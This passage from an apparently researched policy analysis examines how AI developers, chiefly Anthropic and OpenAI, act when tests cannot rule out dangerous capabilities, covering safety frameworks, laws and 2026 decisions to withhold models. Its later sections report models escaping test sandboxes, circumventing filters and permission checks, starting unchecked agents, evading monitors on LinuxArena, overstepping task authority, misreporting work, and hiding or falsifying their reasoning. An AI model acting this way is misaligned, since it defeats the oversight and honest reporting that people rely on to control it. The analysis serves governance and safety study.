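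Delaying release must also have a good chance of answering the question, and restricting it must reduce the expected harm by more than it reduces the benefits. If neither is possible, the developer has to choose between general release and permanent withholding. In the toy decision, withholding is better only if the chance of danger is above about 4.8%, roughly three times the threshold for a delay that settles the question. A developer should therefore say at the start what it hopes to find out, and what it will do if it doesn't find out.

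The case for holding back Opus 4.6 differed by danger. The stronger protections were already in place for AI research, so a delay would mainly have given METR time to review the written safety case before the release. Anthropic had no such protections in place for biological weapons, but a few more weeks of testing would not have supplied the restricted information about attackers that it lacked. Stronger safeguards or a restricted release would have addressed that uncertainty better than a delay.

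## What do company policies and laws say about a danger that cannot be ruled out?

When tests are inconclusive, whether a developer must add safeguards depends on where its safety framework places the burden of proof. According to METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A saturated test does not demonstrate this, so that wording would not require Amazon to add any. If Amazon had promised safeguards unless evaluations showed that the model was below the threshold, the same result would require them.

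The three developers with the most closely watched frameworks have chosen different rules:

| Framework | When extra protections are due | After an inconclusive test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Unless the model is "sufficiently far away" from the threshold | Due |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Varies by danger; for AI research, when Anthropic determines that the threshold is met | Not automatically due for AI research |
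| OpenAI, since April 2025 | When a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" threshold | Not automatically due, though OpenAI has applied them anyway |
| Google DeepMind, since 2025 | When a score passes an alert threshold, set below the critical level | A response plan is due if the score is past the alert threshold |

### Anthropic's old duty and its replacement

Anthropic took on the strictest of these duties in October 2024. It stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and instead required "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An earlier edition of the policy let the company deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards were in place. A model that might have crossed a threshold fits neither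 description exactly, but in practice Anthropic needed the safeguards if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below.

Version 3.0 of the policy ended this duty on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had repeated on its policy page that the AI research threshold was getting harder to rule out, but it gave competition as the main reason for the new policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

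Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe, which leaves the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans depend on the danger. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, so uncertainty about a new model makes little difference. For new weapons as destructive as a pandemic, it would extend those safeguards to more uses of the model. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter and would probably require the second highest of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. The threshold for sabotage by an AI system allows for uncertainty, because a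 system meets it if it could "plausibly" do the damage. For such a system, Anthropic mostly promises disclosure, in the form of reports on the system's abilities and inclinations and on the company's monitoring.

The AI research threshold is the hardest to apply. Models that could replace the whole research staff meet it only if they cost no more than about five times as much as the staff. For a dramatic speed-up to meet it, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, or two years' progress in one, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it about 81-fold.

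Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold is met only if the pace of progress increases. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture self-reinforcing progress, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

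On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

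METR had been similarly uncertain about older models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

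Counting expectations of faster progress allows an earlier response, because benchmarks show the faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of critical development work and use AI systems to search them for threats, systematically test Claude's behaviour, and publish reports with outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

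### What remains of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy included a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that version 3 dropped the pledge to pause, and quoted a board member who objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
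- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The new rule reverses the effect of uncertainty. Anthropic previously had to add protections if it did not know enough about its own model, but now it has no duty to delay if it does not know enough about its rivals' models. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

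"Highly capable" here covers only models past the AI research threshold, so a model that could clearly help someone make a biological weapon would trigger neither promise unless it had passed that threshold too.

Anthropic may still pause in other cases, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

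GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre for AI governance, on balance prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI's argument is a reason not to make such promises, but it doesn't answer the complaint of those who trusted them, because the commitments were supposed to hold even when they became hard to keep.

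### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it would create an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

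OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative" scores, which suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. The duty to have safeguards applies to models that reach a threshold, and this wording does not oblige the company to treat a doubtful case as a positive one. The policy is also vague about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

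In practice, OpenAI has nevertheless considered whether it can rule out a danger. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) then reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical based on the existing thresholds. In November, it described its protections for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rewritten framework may not keep the 2025 wording.

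Google DeepMind's framework deals with uncertainty by letting the company act before it has established that a model is dangerous. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds on the company's tests, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Passing an alert threshold leads to a response plan.

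An early alarm is most useful while the test can still measure further gains in capability. Once a model nears the maximum score, DeepMind knows the model has passed the alert threshold but can't tell from the test how far it is from the critical level. DeepMind then needs the same expert judgement and uplift trials as other developers.

### Three models released as a precaution

Three releases show how precautionary treatment works in practice.

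Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, though it had not established that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold. The model had raised people's scores in a trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models. The safeguards included filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security for the model's files. Anthropic did rule out that the model had crossed the higher threshold.

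Earlier in 2025, OpenAI described its deep research tool, tested without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the launch as High capability anyway. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations for them, and took action against accounts that misused it.

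In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A model meets the High threshold for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out. It added monitoring and offered vetted security professionals fuller access to the model's hacking abilities. The release was partly restricted, because OpenAI could block some requests from ordinary users or send them to a less capable model.

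Precaution caused little delay in these cases because the developers had the safeguards ready. If the threshold had required protections that did not yet exist, the developers would have had to postpone the release or break their own rules. The cases show that developers will accept filters and monitoring without proof of danger, but they are poor evidence that developers would accept a long delay.

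### If a rival releases first

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might even release a model with a "critical risk" in that case. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

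Fortune contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing anything above "medium risk". But that rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than the comparison suggests.

A rival's release can also affect whether a model meets a threshold, depending on how the threshold is defined. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own does not do so uniquely, without relaxing any rule. A fixed baseline prevents developers from using rivals' earlier releases to make their own models look harmless. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best models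 of 2023 as an example.

The argument for these clauses is that holding back a model does little good if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But a saturated test can't show that the other model is as dangerous, so a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's model has the same score could be adding a new danger.

### Laws that enforce the developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law does not set a level of risk at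 which a developer must withhold a model.

How much such a law achieves depends on what the developers have promised. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from developers leaving out promises that at least one competitor had already made.

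All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including pauses. These grades measure written commitments rather than behaviour, and they predate Anthropic's version 3. The public can't count on a developer to be more cautious than its framework requires, though OpenAI was with ChatGPT agent.

Developers may also keep their stronger promises outside the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules. Its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may be hard to enforce under SB 53. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus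 Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, when a company first uses a model whose abilities it doesn't yet understand.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

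### The safety margin in Europe

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to act on uncertainty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. They can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, evaluations that failed to draw out its full ability, and people getting around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

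In the toy decision described earlier, the developer should wait if the chance that its model is above the threshold exceeds 1.5%. To keep the chance that low, the best estimate would have to be at least 1.7 units below the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.8, and about 3.5 units below with a standard deviation of 1.6. The margin must therefore double when the uncertainty doubles. The Code doesn't prescribe any such calculation, and it leaves the developer to set both the margin and the acceptable level of risk.

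Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to challenge those choices. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a release in the EU, but a saturated test doesn't automatically trigger that power.

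Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to withhold a model just because it cannot rule out a danger. Federal rules that would let a regulator require this are still only proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports legislation to slow it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the plan would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

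## What grounds have Anthropic and OpenAI given for withholding models?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld several models from the public or released them with some abilities blocked. The table groups the main decisions by the ground the developer put first: a demonstrated danger, a danger that had not been ruled out, weak safeguards or bad conduct.

| Date | Decision | Developer's main ground |
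|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Danger shown |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra and slows its release | Danger not ruled out |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that it has no plans to release "Model 2" | None of the four |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its training | Danger not ruled out, and conduct |
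| 1 September | Anthropic releases one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Varies by danger |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities limited | Danger shown |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Conduct |

Only OpenAI's first step on Astra was based solely on a danger that the company could not rule out. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that the danger was real.

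### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Maintainers can use that skill to fix flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic decided to give defenders access first through Project Glasswing, which let its partners use the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict the model. The framework has no threshold for hacking, so even the clearest demonstration of hacking ability could not trigger a rule. The restriction was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose to lift it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave hacking out, though he understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough to include.

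Anthropic was also unsure about other dangers, but it did not give that uncertainty as a reason for the restriction. It judged that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability", though with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview was below the AI research threshold. Mythos Preview had saturated many tests, but Anthropic's account doesn't support the conclusion that this was why the public could not use it.

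Uncertainty did briefly delay the model's internal deployment. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The model passed its 24-hour review and went into internal use on 24 February.

In a separate risk update, Anthropic considered the model's misaligned actions, meaning those that conflict with what the developer or user wants. The company did not think these actions significantly raised the risk of serious harm, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

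Anthropic probably would not have withheld Mythos Preview if its only concern had been the saturated tests, since two months earlier it had released Opus 4.6 without clearly ruling out dangerous capabilities in AI research. In June it released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. These releases suggest that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model had demonstrated a danger and suitable safeguards were lacking, and that it was willing to release such a model once it had those safeguards.

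### A risk rating raised because of uncertainty

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering the combined risk from all its models as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), two of the four risk ratings got worse, for different reasons, though neither rose above "low".

Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. To reach the rating, it divided the possible problems into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is the product of three quantities:

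- the probability that the problem exists
- the expected harm if it does
- the fraction of that harm that the company's protections would fail to stop

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that it helps much, because nobody knows how to measure the quantities. They also depend on the same assumption, that Anthropic's models have no strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to plan and act undetected by oversight. If that assumption is wrong, the tests are more likely to have missed misalignment, and monitoring is less likely to stop the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of an undetected problem and that protections would miss 10% of the harm, giving a product of 0.1%. If both figures are five times too low, the true product is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the assumption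 about covert capabilities did.

Recent incidents had given Anthropic reason to be less confident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, which the company had disclosed on 30 July, of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking evaluations with their safeguards deliberately turned off, and an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that was meant to include internet access.

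Mowshowitz points out that the accidental internet access occurred 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He asks whether the company would notice if its models were misbehaving. This is a strong objection because the risk argument relies heavily on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehavior.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low". In terms of the toy decision, its best estimate had hardly changed, but the range of possible error had widened. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and would have chosen it even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's main claims. He also notes that the rating covers only harm a model causes on purpose, not honest mistakes. Much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was incidental to what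 the models were trying to do, so a low rating leaves out an important kind of accident.

The higher rating did not stop any release. For this danger, the framework mostly commits Anthropic to disclosure, and 18 days later the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did, however, halt hacking evaluations by outside parties and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1, although one of its tests showed an increase in covert capabilities. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor catching it, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that it had also introduced a stronger monitor. Mythos 5.1 got past that monitor in 22% of attempts when it did not reason in writing first and in 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview had got past the older monitor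 in 15% of attempts in both settings. The stronger monitor therefore offset the model's improvement only when the model reasoned in writing first.

The other rating that got worse, for known chemical and biological weapons, did so because safeguards failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when it first released a model with them, until it fixed the gap eleven months later, in April 2026. The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the report. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to identify, which limits the danger, but the filters were central to the precautions under which Anthropic released Opus 4.

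### A new test for AI research

Anthropic left its rating for AI research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its most concrete tests had saturated, and it saw early signs that progress might be accelerating. Recent models had passed the highest human thresholds on many of the old programming tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic had a partial replacement in CoBench, which uses problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages, and has to find the root cause of a fault. Another model compares its answer with the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In the August report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

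CoBench restores part of the inability argument. If replacing the staff requires a score of 85%, a model at 50% can't replace them. But Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 lost points because it ran shorter investigations. CoBench also can't rule out that a model unable to replace anyone could still speed up research dramatically.

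METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. It also used scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member, and a source it could not disclose. It found the model impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's conclusion is useful outside support, although much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

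Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the bend in its capability index. In April the steeper line could have meant that progress was speeding up. By September several more models had continued at roughly the earlier rate from a higher starting point, so Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a single jump. Ten weeks later it told investors that it had met the AI research threshold. The September data were evidence against an acceleration that had already happened, but they provided little evidence about whether one was just beginning, because the company's measures lag behind events.

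### What Anthropic released despite its doubts

The shared system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 blurs the difference between a danger the company has shown and one it has not ruled out. In the summary, the company judges that the model "has" the lower level of biological weapons capability. In the detailed section, it finds this difficult to say with full confidence and describes earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having the capability.

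The evidence for the lower threshold had become stronger. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that counts as a sign of the capability, but not proof. The safeguards are the same whether or not the model has the capability, so the uncertainty matters little in practice as long as they work.

Anthropic had changed the definition of its higher weapons threshold. In April it was "significant help" to teams trying to make new and far more destructive weapons. The company admitted that, read very literally, this would include Mythos Preview and many other models, because they already made such teams more productive. It chose a narrower interpretation and expected to revise the wording. By September, to meet the threshold, a model had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Mowshowitz thinks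 this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will ignore other ways a model could help. He would also like companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it should not count.

One of Anthropic's exercises shows how hard the new threshold is to apply. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

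The exercise is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can substitute for specialists. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't be used to measure how much the model contributed, and planning a defence for a crop differs from making a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. As a precaution, Anthropic still applied wider restrictions on biology than it had for weaker models.

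Anthropic treated a test of political influence campaigns differently. A version of the model without refusals scored in the range associated with the company's upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. That is a fair reading of the score, but it does not rule out the danger. Anthropic released the model after seeing the result.

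For hacking, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of the two tiers in its compliance framework, but noted that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. It chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 and accepted that the model's filters would block some harmless requests. So for both biology and hacking, Anthropic's doubts led it to block more of what the public model could do, but not to withhold the model.

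### Model 2

Anthropic also disclosed a model that it has no plans to release, though it did not claim that the model is too dangerous. The August report calls it Model 2 and describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. The same is true of Model 1, which is less powerful.

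Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons. Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, Anthropic may consider it too dangerous, or the company may worry that releasing it would help rivals catch up. He points out that it led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month's progress, but scored 62.8% on CoBench, 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5. Those figures are consistent with Anthropic having built the model for its own work, but they don't show why the company is withholding it.

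Withholding a model is therefore not evidence that its developer considers it dangerous. The decision also doesn't indicate safety, since people inside Anthropic are using Model 2 and the company's AI research tests can no longer measure improvements well. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI with human-level general abilities if it kept developing such models internally while other companies slowed down.

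### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a developer restricting a model because it could not rule out a danger. Events moved quickly:

- **6 August:** After several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical hacking abilities.
- **7 August:** It announces this publicly and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements.
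- **18 August:** It announces a two-week pause in part of its training, with its largest planned run still on hold.
- **28 August:** It lifts the hold on that run.
- **1 September:** It announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold.
- **3 September:** It begins releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI based its first conclusion on expert views and on test results that showed "significant advancements" in hacking and autonomous programming. It announced this conclusion the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to expand its testing and security, and to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

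OpenAI had rated its earlier models High for hacking and was unsure whether Astra had reached the next level, Critical. Astra's conduct was not the reason for withholding it. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Astra tested OpenAI's caution more than ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex did, because the company had to stop some internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios reported that OpenAI's framework required the slower development, but the framework requires this only for models that reach the threshold. OpenAI was therefore either reading the rule broadly or acting as if Astra had already reached the threshold.

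By 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and no longer described the danger as uncertain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

The wait therefore settled the question, as waiting did in the toy decision. But it is easier to show through tests that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If Astra had been just below the threshold, 25 more days of testing might have left OpenAI as unsure as before. So the case supports a short delay when a model appears close to a threshold, but it doesn't show that such a delay can confirm that a model is below it.

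OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and describes much stronger protections against harmful hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

When OpenAI held Astra back in early August, it did not know how dangerous the model was and did not have all the protections it would need if the model turned out to be Critical. By September it had confirmed the danger and believed that its protections were good enough, so it released the model. The delay gave OpenAI time to work on both the evidence and the protections, so we can't tell from this case how long it would have waited for more evidence if the protections had been ready from the start.

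OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is also hard to compare with Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, yet it placed the more capable Mythos 5.1 in its lower hacking tier. The upper tier requires a model to run complete operations autonomously, develop new ways to attack and adapt to keep its access. OpenAI's threshold concerns unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Two models with similar abilities could therefore get different labels, and the "Critical" rating does not by itself mean that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

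### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI gave two grounds for its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first was how models had behaved in the incident at Hugging Face, and the second was early evidence that a different model, Astra, might have Critical capabilities. Both led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring, its containment of models and its efforts to make them behave as intended throughout training.

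The two-week pause applied to models that OpenAI meant to deploy. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training carries its own danger because the model takes actions as it learns and may do harm long before anyone decides whether to release it. Restricting public access would not have prevented an incident like the one at Hugging Face, in which models caused the damage while they were being tested.

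The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks independently) got around a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later announced that it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI planned to resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

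The reports differ on which incident led to the pause, but both attribute it to the models' conduct rather than to a saturated test or a capability threshold. The conduct varied in seriousness. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* notes that the models accessed information that was already public at two of the government bodies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. This is far less harmful than breaking into another company's systems, though an agent that reaches one website it shouldn't could do something worse on the next.

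### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer to the public in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and authorisation, and also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping to those limits and avoiding "laziness". A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful than one that gives up, but it may also go around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose, such as a missing permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the training that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to overstep its limits, though OpenAI did not say this was the cause.

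OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it held back the successor, and limited who could use Astra's Critical hacking abilities. Limiting access would be less effective against a model that oversteps its authority, because the model could cause harm even when a trustworthy user gives it a harmless task.

A model's conduct is easier to observe than an unknown ability, but testing still can't rule out future misbehaviour, especially if the model can recognise a test. One bad action is enough to show that a model can misbehave. OpenAI had such evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not have to cite uncertainty as its reason for withholding the model. It would face that uncertainty later, when deciding whether a corrected version was safe to release.

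OpenAI calls its safety standard "extremely high" but did not give a rate of violations or say what rate it would accept. Anthropic published a little more about Mythos 5.1. It found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and occasionally started other agents with their permission checks turned off. During outside testing, the model also exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic considered that incident minor and released the model.

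A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 such cases per million completions. Without a comparable figure from OpenAI, nobody outside the companies can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than Mythos 5.1 or whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard.

### Staff warnings in November

On 24 November Axios published warnings from more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about debates inside the two companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models. Some want the companies to use future models only internally, some want them to stop training new models, and others think the problems can be fixed.

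Their concerns are mainly about control. They describe models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that learn to get around safeguards when doing so brings a higher reward. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Of the four grounds, these claims fall under conduct and weak safeguards. Hidden or false reasoning also makes abilities harder to measure, since testers often read a model's reasoning to check whether it cheated or held back.

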